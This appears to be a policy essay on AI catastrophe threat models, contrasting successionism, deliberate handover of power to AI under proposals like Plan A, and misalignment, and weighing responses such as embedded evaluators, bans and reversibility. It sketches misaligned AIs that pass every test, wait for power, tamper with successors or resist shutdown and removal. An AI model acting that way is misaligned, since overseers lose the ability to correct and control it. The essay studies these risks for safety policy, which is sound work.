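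The argument about rivals can be sound. Suppose a rival will build superintelligence anyway, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. A more careful company would run a 10% risk and has an even chance of finishing first, so by joining the race it lowers the overall risk to 15%. But any company can believe it is the more careful one, and if competition makes both companies hurry and adds five points to each one's risk, the overall risk returns to 20%.

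The benefits are a strong reason to build AI eventually, but a weaker reason to build it this year. About 60 million people die each year. Even if advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay that lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save more living people than would die during the delay, because 1% of 8.3 billion is 83 million. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10% or more should find it plausible that a year of safety work could lower it by one point.

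In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how people build and govern it. As a small first step, Amodei said that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that the 14-day restriction amounts to slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

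### Intent, recklessness and negligence

Criminal law has long dealt with people who cause deaths they didn't want. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, distinguishes four states of mind, and each has a counterpart among people who might cause an AI catastrophe.

| State of mind | What it means | Someone who builds a catastrophic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting the result | Wants humanity gone |
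| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the result | Is sure everyone will die but wants the money |
| Recklessness | Consciously taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Sees a 20% chance of extinction and has no good enough reason to proceed |
| Negligence | Failing to notice such a risk when one should have | Never looks into warnings that a careful engineer would have checked |

Most of the people who contribute to gradual disempowerment would not even be negligent. A shopkeeper who buys an automatic till can't reasonably foresee the end of human self-government, and her purchase contributes almost nothing to it. A parliament that hears detailed warnings and never discusses them is more to blame, because it has the duty and the power to act.

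Developers who say their work carries a sizeable risk and continue anyway are taking that risk knowingly, so they can't claim to be merely negligent. They are reckless if the risk is unjustified. A surgeon may perform an operation that kills one patient in five if the patient agrees and would otherwise die. An AI company imposes its risk on billions of people who haven't agreed, and many of them would live for decades without its product. The company would need very strong reasons to continue, and the argument that a rival would do it anyway is strong only if joining the race makes the outcome safer.

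Recklessness can deserve severe blame. In 1945 James Malone, a Pennsylvania teenager, put one bullet in a five-chamber revolver, held it against a friend's side and pulled the trigger three times, killing him on the third. Malone said he hadn't meant to harm him, but the state's supreme court upheld his murder conviction. Someone who thinks AI companies are gambling in a similar way can therefore blame their leaders severely without claiming that they want anyone dead. Amodei's rejection of the dice comparison makes developers more answerable for the result, because it implies that they can lower the risk and have to explain why they haven't lowered it further.

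### Whether the risk-takers chose replacement

People who knowingly risk humanity's replacement choose that risk and could stop, but they don't necessarily intend the replacement. A person intends an outcome only if it is their goal or a means to it. Suppose a founder accepts a 20% risk of extinction to build superintelligence, and her company succeeds, cures cancer and leaves humans in charge. She has everything she wanted, while a successionist would consider the same result a failure.

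The distinction matters less as the probability rises. A man who blows up an airliner to collect insurance on its cargo can't excuse himself by saying he would have been glad if the passengers had survived. A founder who was 99% sure that her system would kill everyone would be about as guilty as someone who wanted it to. Most of the people quoted here give much lower probabilities. MIRI's estimate is closer to 99%, but a founder who sincerely disagrees with it isn't acting on MIRI's beliefs. She may be culpably wrong, but that is a different charge from going ahead while believing MIRI is right.

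Calling all of these people successionists would also misidentify what has to change. In the race between two companies, replacing a successionist with a founder who loves humanity might not slow the company down. If she expects her rival to race, she still does better by racing (−10) than by holding back (−16).

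## Handing control to AI on purpose while wanting humans to live

Supporters of a handover want a superintelligent AI to be in charge, if it works, because they think humans would live better or more safely that way. They differ from founders racing to build superintelligence, who usually expect people to stay in charge if their systems work. Like successionists, supporters of a handover would give up power deliberately, but they would be appalled if people died as a result.

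In October 2026 Scott Alexander defended the idea in an essay called "Against Against Handover". Critics tend to lump it with successionism, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, but Alexander separated the two. He uses "successionist" for someone who thinks AI should rule the Earth even if that means overriding human interests. A "handoverist" puts human interests first but thinks aligned AI in positions of control may serve them best. Alexander finds the handoverist's view plausible, and says almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

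### What people would hand over

Alexander's essay describes five kinds of handover, which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. "Kemalist" alludes to Turkey's army, which long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and overthrew several elected governments. "Night Watchman" alludes to the night-watchman state, which protects people from violence and theft and leaves nearly everything else to them. An AI in either role would presumably decide much less than God, the version that Teslo thinks Alexander favours.

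In one version, people build a godlike AI, conclude that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". The AI would then decide everything, including whether humans ever make decisions again. People could check the AI only before handing over control, and Teslo doubts they could ever establish that such a system was benevolent.

The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, which the forecasting group behind *AI 2027* published in July 2026. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Alexander wrote some of the text but is not one of its credited authors. He explains the plan on his blog, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

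1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips, find about 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect.
2. They let AI improve at an agreed pace, then pause in the mid-2030s when it reaches the level of the best human minds.
3. Billions of these AIs work on alignment, while others work on most of the world's other problems.
4. Once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, perhaps around 2040, they give them the "sovereignty layer" of government.

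The sovereignty layer is the final say over powers such as nuclear weapons. The American president and the Chinese leader would still make day-to-day policy. If someone attempted a coup and tried to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI controlling them would refuse.

Until the handover, the plan confines the AIs to guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying an AI out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do and report anything suspicious to humans. Researchers also build some misaligned systems on purpose, under extremely tight control, to see what they attempt.

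The weak point is the certainty that the fourth step requires. People would be relying on alignment research done mostly by the AIs whose alignment is in question. Alexander acknowledges this circularity and hopes that, at best, the research will produce a more mathematical kind of AI that people can prove to be aligned. That would help, because a simple program can check a formal proof no matter who wrote it. But somebody would still have to define "aligned" exactly, and even a valid proof wouldn't protect people if the definition were wrong.

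Alexander describes no procedure for taking the sovereignty layer back from the AI, and a good one would be hard to design. The AI is there to stop humans from misusing the weapons. If a president could reclaim them with a signature, a president planning a coup could do the same. Requiring the votes of nine-tenths of humanity would prevent that, but a misaligned AI that held the missiles might not honour the result.

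### The case for giving up control

The simplest argument for handing control to AI is that it would do the job better. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, people who hold this view reason that once AI is clearly better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, keeping people in control makes no sense and may even be wrong. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if statistics show that these cars crash less.

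The comparison supports handing over driving, but it is much weaker for governing. The evidence about cars comes from millions of trips, and a city that dislikes the results can take the cars off its roads. Nobody can test a handover of government a million times. People could test an AI in smaller jobs first, such as managing a reservoir, but a misaligned AI that was waiting for more power would also do those jobs well, so the tests would not expose it.

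A stronger argument is that humans are dangerous rulers. Plan A's handover is meant to deal with what Alexander calls misaligned people, rather than misaligned machines. He points out that the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, until tensions over Ukraine led to their suspension in 2023, and that the last one expired in 2026. An agreement to hold back AI could collapse in the same way. One side might also use hidden chips to build a military AI, although the AI Futures Project estimates that this would take more than a decade to work. Meanwhile, people would keep their nuclear weapons and might learn to engineer worse plagues.

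Some invented numbers illustrate the limits of this argument. Suppose that humans who keep these powers have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. Over a century, that comes to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A handover with a 5% chance of going wrong looks better if the AI would then prevent every catastrophe that humans might have caused. But if ten more years of research would cut the 5% to 2%, waiting would be better, because ten years of human rule would add about 1%, for a total of about 3%.

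On these assumptions, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the handover's risk by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. The argument therefore supports an eventual handover but gives little reason to do it soon. Alexander agrees that people should wait, but thinks the delay should last decades rather than centuries.

### Consent and self-determination

Teslo objects to the handover even if the AI keeps every promise, because people would live comfortably but no longer decide their civilisation's direction. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to the handover. In a post quoted in *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), she adds that this reverses Silicon Valley's founding myth, because for the first time the stated goal of a technology is to reduce human agency.

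American opinion is mostly on her side. In the Blue Rose survey that Teslo reported, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 67% had a negative view of a future run by AI. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But people who dislike an "AI-run future" might still accept an AI that only guarded the missiles. In the 2025 poll of young likely voters, 35% were willing to let an AI control the world's largest militaries.

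Support among specialists is harder to measure. Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the labs supports handover. This is an informed impression from her first weeks in San Francisco. The gap between these people and the public may be narrower than it sounds. Fifty-nine percent of the Blue Rose respondents rejected living under superintelligent AI, but some of the rest were presumably unsure. If 15% were unsure, as on a question about a world without work, about 26% would accept it.

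Even a majority in favour wouldn't fully answer Teslo's question about consent, because a permanent handover also binds people who haven't been born. Constitutions do this too, but later generations can amend them.

### No single will to serve

The writer Jack Despain Zhou had mostly stayed out of arguments about AI risk, but his daughter was about to be born and he felt he had to take part. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, attacks the idea that an AI could be aligned with humanity at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

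1. Every person, and every group of people, is a coalition of conflicting wills.
2. Humanity therefore has no single will that an AI could carry out.
3. A settlement that ended the conflict for good would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it.
4. Nobody, human or machine, can be trusted with final authority over all these wills.

The argument is strongest against the version of handover called God, because an AI that arranges the whole world has to decide whose wishes prevail. Plan A partly answers this, since countries, companies or individuals could give AIs their own values and the AIs would bargain over any conflicts. But Alexander himself calls this bargaining "incomprehensible", so people who lost out might never learn why.

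Zhou also says that perfect alignment is impossible, since no complex mind is even aligned with itself. But judges have mixed motives too, and many are fair enough to keep. More importantly, a country can remove a bad judge. Zhou's argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent handover than against giving AI a great deal of authority that people can take back.

### The "silent consensus"

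Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry expect a handover without wanting one. In an October lecture, he described a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force behind society, and he urged his audience to reject it. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a published version of the lecture, Ball says the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

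The employee who told Teslo he expected permanent rule by AI fits Ball's description, since he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence and saw no alternative to AI rule once it arrived. Others reject the description, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike has disavowed the view, according to Mowshowitz. Surveying people only on whether they expect a handover would group the employee, who was resigned to one, with Alexander, who thinks one could be good.

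### Whether opponents have a better plan

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepts that people don't want a handover and says it isn't a good solution. But he argues that, apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he has seen is worse or too unstable to last. He thinks most AI companies and their leaders know this and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that somebody will think of something.

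The instability comes from competition, which can push companies and armies to leave more and more decisions to AI until people have lost control without agreeing to a handoff. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" similarly says that it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goals were.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed an alternative in which people use AI to monitor AI and keep aligned systems far enough ahead that no misaligned one could endanger the world. Barak doesn't think this will happen on the current path. Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent but points out that the proposal needs a limit on how fast AI improves, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

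Mowshowitz's argument is about what to do if superintelligence exists, so it isn't a reason to build it. Someone who accepts his argument but can't accept a handover should oppose building superintelligence. Many people hold a similar view, and 45% of people in the Blue Rose survey wanted no superintelligent agents to exist.

Plan A also offers part of another answer, because its inspections hold AI at roughly the human level for several years before anyone gives up sovereignty. Alexander doubts that such a pause could last much beyond a few decades, because agreements break down and better chips and methods would eventually let a university laboratory train a dangerous system. But a few decades is a long time to look for a better plan. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doesn't endorse the proposal as written but thinks its details deserve serious work.

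### What Anthropic's leaders have said

The argument became a public dispute on November 25, when Mills published her report for Axios. Unnamed people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions told her that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Critics of the view described it as forfeiting "free will", a phrase the headline also used. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

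Amodei replied that the claim about his views was "absurd" and that people should never "sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". According to Castro, Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which he thinks would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. He also distinguished letting AI govern people from letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios said it stood by its report.

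BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) points out that Dario Amodei's reply left out some of his earlier remarks. In a February interview with *The New York Times*, he said that society would want to let AI decide "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But he has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what the systems think makes sense to reward in humans.

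Most of this is compatible with the denial. A hospital that lets a machine set drug doses hasn't given up self-government, and it can go back to using doctors. The remark about distributing resources comes closer to describing a handover, because deciding who gets what is much of what governments do. But Amodei offered it as a possibility, and said the AI's judgements could derive from human values.

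An Anthropic slide that came to light in a lawsuit described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces it to a 2023 deck and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. According to Parekh, Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff".

Williams argues that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from what he calls the much more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz found that Amodei's denial matched his other public statements. His colleagues' statements make it more likely that handover has support near the top of the company, but they are much weaker evidence of what Amodei himself wants.

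The journalist Garrison Lovely makes a different complaint in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026). Lovely argues that Amodei can't claim to favour democratic control while building machines to replace people, since nobody voted for that. If the objection is good, it applies to Anthropic's competitors too.

Those competitors have rejected handover in stronger terms. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and said that curing cancer in exchange for all human control would be "a terrible sales pitch". Amodei replied that unnamed rivals were repeating slogans about human control without building anything different.

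All three men run or help run companies that need the public's trust, so these statements aren't strong evidence of what they would do with a superintelligence. Their companies' practices would be better evidence, which is one reason to want the reports on automation that the safety organisation Apollo Research has called for.

### How a well-meant handover goes wrong

Suppose the AIs in Plan A's data centres have a goal slightly different from the one people intended. They are about as capable as the best human scientists, and they can't get past the guards and the slow connections, so they have no way to take over by force. They do excellent research and pass every test. People conclude that the AIs are aligned and give them control of the missiles. Soon afterwards the AIs begin to build a superintelligence that shares their goal. By the time people notice that something is wrong, they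 can no longer take back control.

This catastrophe needed people to choose the handover, the AIs to be misaligned, and the transfer to be irreversible. Without any one of these, it would not have happened. Let *h* be the probability of a handover, *m* the probability that the AI is misaligned if one takes place, and *r* the probability that people can't undo a handover to a misaligned AI. The risk from this route is then

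*h* × *m* × *r*.

If *h* is 50%, *m* is 10% and *r* is 80%, the risk is 4%. Refusing the handover would remove all of this risk, and so would making certain that the AI was aligned. The handover and the misalignment are therefore each responsible for 100% of the risk.

Phenylketonuria is a similar case. Children with the disease inherit two faulty copies of a gene, so their bodies can't break down part of the protein in an ordinary diet, and eating that diet damages their brains. A special diet from soon after birth prevents most of the harm, and so would a working gene, so it makes no sense to ask how much of the damage is genetic and how much comes from food. Asking whether people's choice or the AI's misalignment was *the* cause of the catastrophe is the same mistake. Asking which of them people can change is more useful. Hospitals screen newborns and change their diet because that is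 much easier than changing the gene.

The choice to hand over control matters this much only if the AI couldn't have taken control anyway. If it was already a superintelligence that could overpower people, a formal handover would only have made that easier. This is a large difference between Plan A and the version of handover called God. Plan A transfers power before anyone builds a superintelligence, so the transfer could decide the outcome. In the God version, a misaligned godlike AI might take control without waiting for people's instructions.

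This kind of catastrophe refutes the necessity claim, because it can happen without anyone wanting humanity replaced. It doesn't support the main-threat claim unless successionists tipped the decision. For example, their votes might decide a close referendum if they backed a handover in the hope that the AI would later get rid of humans. A voter who wants humans to live might also back a handover while believing there is a 5% chance that the AI is misaligned. She would be acting in good faith, but she would be risking other people's lives as well as her own.

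### If the handover goes as planned

A handover to an aligned AI could still be a catastrophe in the sense used here, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. Whether the God version counts depends on what the AI would do if people asked it to step down. If it would agree, humanity still has that power and is choosing not to use it, but if it would refuse because it knew better, the loss is permanent even if everyone is happy. The two cases could look the same until someone asked.

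The AI's willingness to step down would also matter little if people had forgotten how to manage without it. After AI had run the courts and power stations for several generations, few humans might be able to run them. To remain able to take back control, a country would have to keep training judges and engineers it didn't otherwise need.

Plan A is a harder case, because people would keep their governments and lose mainly the ability to do things that few of them want done. Germany's constitution already bars amendments to some principles, including human dignity, and Germans still govern themselves. But they could adopt a new constitution, and they control the courts and the army that enforce the present one. Under Plan A, people couldn't replace the AI if it refused to go. The superintelligences that followed would help plan humanity's future "in consultation with human governments", and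 a government that is only consulted may have no veto. If people could never withdraw the AI's final say, the plan's success would count as a catastrophe in this report.

Alexander could fairly object that this definition is too broad. In Plan A's story, every citizen's yearly income from the state reaches the equivalent of $1.6 million in 2035, and medicine cures many diseases. A person could sensibly prefer that to the present world, and would certainly prefer it to extinction. I call both outcomes catastrophes because people can't correct either one afterwards, though they aren't equally bad.

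Being able to remove an AI from power matters even when the AI is benevolent, because people's idea of a good society changes. If the governments of 1800 had given permanent control to an AI that faithfully shared their values, it might still be protecting slavery. Plan A proposes that people settle in advance how far the AIs should obey governments, follow humanity's general will, or search for moral truths on their own. An AI free to revise its makers' morals might have abolished slavery early, but it might also have reached conclusions that nearly everyone hated. If people could still remove the AI, they wouldn't have to get that balance right the first time.

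## What each threat model recommends

Each response to AI risk blocks a particular step toward catastrophe, so its value depends on which threat model is correct. For example, a reliable way to remove an AI from power would limit the damage from a handover that went wrong. But it would do little to stop a founder who wanted machines to take over, because he would make sure nobody could use it.

### Persuasion, disclosure and limits on who decides

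Public argument sometimes changes minds, so it could reduce the number of people who want humanity replaced. *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely, 2024) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, at seventeen, published a manifesto demanding a digital superintelligence that would solve all of humanity's problems. Over the next decade he came to fear such a superintelligence. But his warnings also seem to have attracted people who wanted to build AI. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, partly by helping DeepMind get early funding.

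If misalignment is the main danger, persuading successionists to change their minds would help only a little. Some people would care more about avoiding a disaster, but engineers still wouldn't know what goals their systems had learned.

A government could try to identify successionists by requiring the heads of leading AI companies to disclose, with penalties for lying, whether they want humans to stay in control and whether they would accept human extinction if machines flourished afterwards. Employees and shareholders could act on the answers. A determined successionist would lie, but if the lie came out, a board or a prosecutor would have grounds to remove him. Disclosure would do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe caused by misalignment, because a founder who builds a catastrophic system by mistake can truthfully say that she wants humanity to live.

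Limits on who may decide depend less on honesty. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) wants a balance of power in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest. He takes the idea from James Madison, who doubted that "parchment barriers" would restrain people seeking power and wanted rival powers to check one another. Ball also wants any high-stakes AI action that affects bystanders to be traceable to a responsible human or a human-controlled organisation.

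In an AI company, a balance of power could mean requiring three people to approve the release of a powerful system. If each has an independent 5% chance of favouring replacement, the chance that all three do is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. That advantage disappears if the chief executive is one of the three and picks the other two. The rule also protects less against misalignment, because three people reading the same reassuring test results will probably make the same mistake.

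### Making it a crime

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, would go further. Responding to Page and Sutton, he told Lovely that what they wanted was "playing dice with humanity's future" and that it should be a crime. When Lovely asked what he would outlaw, Bengio said attempts to create AI that is powerful enough to overpower humanity and has its "own self-interest by design".

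A prosecutor would have to prove that the system could overpower humanity and that somebody had designed it to have interests of its own. Nobody can safely test whether a system could overpower humanity, so a workable law would need a substitute, such as a limit on the computing power used in training. The law would also have to punish the attempt, as drunk driving laws do, because the courts might not survive a successful one.

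Because of the words "by design", Bengio's proposed law would apply only to people who want AI to have its own interests. A company that trained a coding agent and accidentally got one that sought power would not have broken the law, even though its agent might behave identically to one designed to have its own interests. If misalignment is the main threat, the proposal as he stated it would therefore prevent few catastrophes.

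A parliament could widen the offence to cover anyone who consciously takes a substantial risk of producing such a system. That would probably apply to every leading laboratory. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%, and a prosecutor could cite that as evidence that he knew the risk. Executives would then have a strong reason to stop discussing the danger in public.

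### Better alignment and outside inspectors

Alignment research is the most direct response to misalignment, because a system with the intended goal would have no reason to wait for a chance to seize power. Until that research is finished, outside evaluators can look for warning signs.

Until recently, external evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model used inside a company might also tamper with its successor before either was released.

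Apollo Research's remedy is embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six staff would spend four months at OpenAI. They planned to investigate whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal it.

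OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits of its work. On December 4, less than three weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for a definite finding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored what they found.

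Embedded evaluators would also give some protection against successionists, since they might, for example, notice an engineer disabling a safeguard. But they look for models that secretly work against their developers, so they would pass a system that obeyed a chief executive who wanted humanity gone.

### Slowing down

A slower pace would give alignment researchers and evaluators more time. Amodei proposed in November that US law require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and general pacing of the most advanced AI. He also wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without needing people. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

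In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want AI laboratories to agree on these limits and to show that their safeguards are good enough before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

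The limits would be "evolving". In the brief commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That may be too harsh, but if companies can keep raising a limit, somebody else needs to decide when they may raise it. OpenAI suggests tracking progress by perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. Companies could at least agree on how to calculate it, though it doesn't show whether a system seeks power.

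In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy research organisation, has since made 23 recommendations on the subject. One is that the United States and China use their existing talks to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways to verify an agreement.

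### Designs for a ban

In October 2025, researchers and public figures launched a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support for going ahead. Tens of thousands of people signed it.

The statement didn't explain how to enforce such a ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, present MIRI's design, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries with four main rules:

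1. Nobody may train an AI system with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs approval and monitoring.
2. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
3. Inspectors locate existing chips, track new ones and check what people use them for.
4. Countries prohibit research that would lead toward superintelligence or make cheating easier.

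The first rule is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, four times the cap. The fourth rule is necessary because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power. If efficiency doubled every year, after five years a training run at the cap would achieve what takes 32 times as many calculations today.

The ban also has to be global. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

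They concede that the agreement would mean giving up the American lead and some benefits of AI, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They think it would work technically if countries adopted it now, but say that the political will doesn't yet exist.

Unlike most responses to misalignment, a ban works about as well against successionists, because they need chips as much as anyone. The exception is a successionist inside a government that enforces the ban, who might run a secret project while inspectors held everyone else back. A ban also doesn't change what people want, so a founder who wanted humanity replaced could wait for it to end.

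### Keeping transfers of power reversible

Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) defines an AI handoff as the process by which people hand over significant decision-making power to AI systems. The definition covers both a formal handover and a gradual drift in which nobody decides to give up that power.

A democratic vote can stop a formal handover. A country could require its legislature to approve any transfer of lasting power to AI, with the approval expiring after, say, five years unless renewed. Few people seem to share the successionists' view, so they would struggle to win such a vote openly. A vote is a weaker defence against misalignment because voters can't tell whether a system is only pretending to be aligned, and legislators who have come to depend on it may renew its powers without much thought. A vote does even less against drift. Ball warns that people can lose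 power even while they still elect representatives.

Being able to reverse a handover helps if the voters were wrong to approve it. The earlier calculation gave a 4% risk from a handover, assuming an 80% chance that people couldn't undo a bad one. Cutting that chance to 40% would halve the risk to 2%, even if nobody understood alignment any better. But people would need to be able to remove the AI from power without its cooperation, for example by keeping separate control of its electricity supply.

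Drift is harder to vote on because it has no single moment of decision. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo wants AI companies to report to the government how much of their research they have automated. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a similar rule in October (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

Such reports would have had a large change to record. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told a US Senate subcommittee in September that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February (Hobbhahn 2026, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*). This doesn't mean that Claude makes 26% of the important decisions, and a government would need to know which decisions people still make. But a rise that steep in about seven months suggests that an annual report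 would come too late.

These reports would also help against a deliberate plot, because a founder who wanted humanity replaced would need help from far fewer colleagues if AI did nearly all the research. A report that 95% of a company's research no longer involved people would therefore be a warning under either threat model.

### How many catastrophes each response would prevent

In the earlier invented example, 10 of 100 futures were catastrophic, and people who wanted humanity replaced caused 1 of the 10. If misalignment is what makes handovers fail, it was involved in 6 of the 10, counting the 2 failed handovers and the 4 cases in which builders knew the risk.

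To see how much depends on these shares, suppose instead that people who wanted humanity replaced caused 6 of the 10 catastrophes, and that killing for other reasons, failed handovers, misaligned systems and drift caused 1 each. The table shows how many would remain after each response.

| Response | Misalignment involved in 6 of 10 | Wanted replacement behind 6 of 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Halve wanted replacement | 9.5 | 7 |
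| Halve both misalignment routes | 7 | 9 |
| Halve every route with a halt | 5 | 5 |

A halt is the best response under both threat models, and the only one whose result doesn't depend on which model is right. Someone unsure which to believe would have good reason to favour a halt, if one were available.

But the table assumes that every response succeeds. Suppose countries have a 20% chance of agreeing to a halt, while an alignment programme has a 60% chance of halving the misalignment routes. In the first column, pursuing the halt leaves an average of 9 catastrophes (10 − 0.2 × 5), and pursuing the alignment programme leaves 8.2 (10 − 0.6 × 3). The alignment programme therefore prevents more catastrophes on average, even though a successful halt would prevent more than a successful programme.

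The table also leaves out the downsides of each response. Arguing with a few hundred successionists would take little effort, whereas a halt would delay medicines that might save millions of lives. The responses can also be combined. Halving both wanted replacement and the misalignment routes would leave 6.5 catastrophes in the first column and 6 in the second.

### Where the responses conflict

Some responses to one threat can make the other worse. For example, better alignment helps whoever controls the system, including someone who wants humanity gone. In the first column, halving the misalignment routes prevents 3 catastrophes, so alignment research would do more harm than good only if it raised deliberate replacements from 1 to more than 4. In the second column, halving those routes prevents only 1 catastrophe, so the research would do more harm than good if it raised deliberate replacements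 from 6 to more than 7. The more likely deliberate replacement is, the more important it is to restrict who can use powerful systems before making them obedient.

Public attention is also limited. If people think of AI risk as a plot by those who despise humanity, they may see a laboratory head who loves her children but cuts testing short as one of the good people. Her company would still be racing its rivals even if a campaign drove every successionist out of the industry.

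The opposite mistake is to treat every danger as an engineering problem. A founder who would be content for machines to replace humanity can still pay for alignment research and answer every question about how his models behave. He can also hide what he would tell an obedient superintelligence to do without lying, as long as nobody asks him.

AI companies also disagree about whether to protect the welfare of AI systems. Anthropic has banned extreme cruelty toward its models, although it says it is highly uncertain whether they have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026). He argues that models told in training that their welfare matters will become very hard to control.

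He has a point, since a system that valued its own welfare might resist being switched off. But a system that only wanted to finish its work might resist too, so avoiding the subject of welfare wouldn't make AI controllable. A rule against cruelty also doesn't give a model any say over its own shutdown. Legal rights to go on running would give it that say and make a handover much harder to reverse.

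The Center for AI Safety has proposed removing whatever traits might give AI systems a claim to rights. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *AI #197* that this would badly damage alignment and set people and AI against each other. He thinks people who don't want such systems should consider not building them.

### What governments have done

Loss of control now appears in several laws and proposals. Apollo Research lists California's Senate Bill 53, Illinois's Senate Bill 315, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a proposed federal AI Risk Evaluation Act.

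The White House has preferred voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on September 29, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

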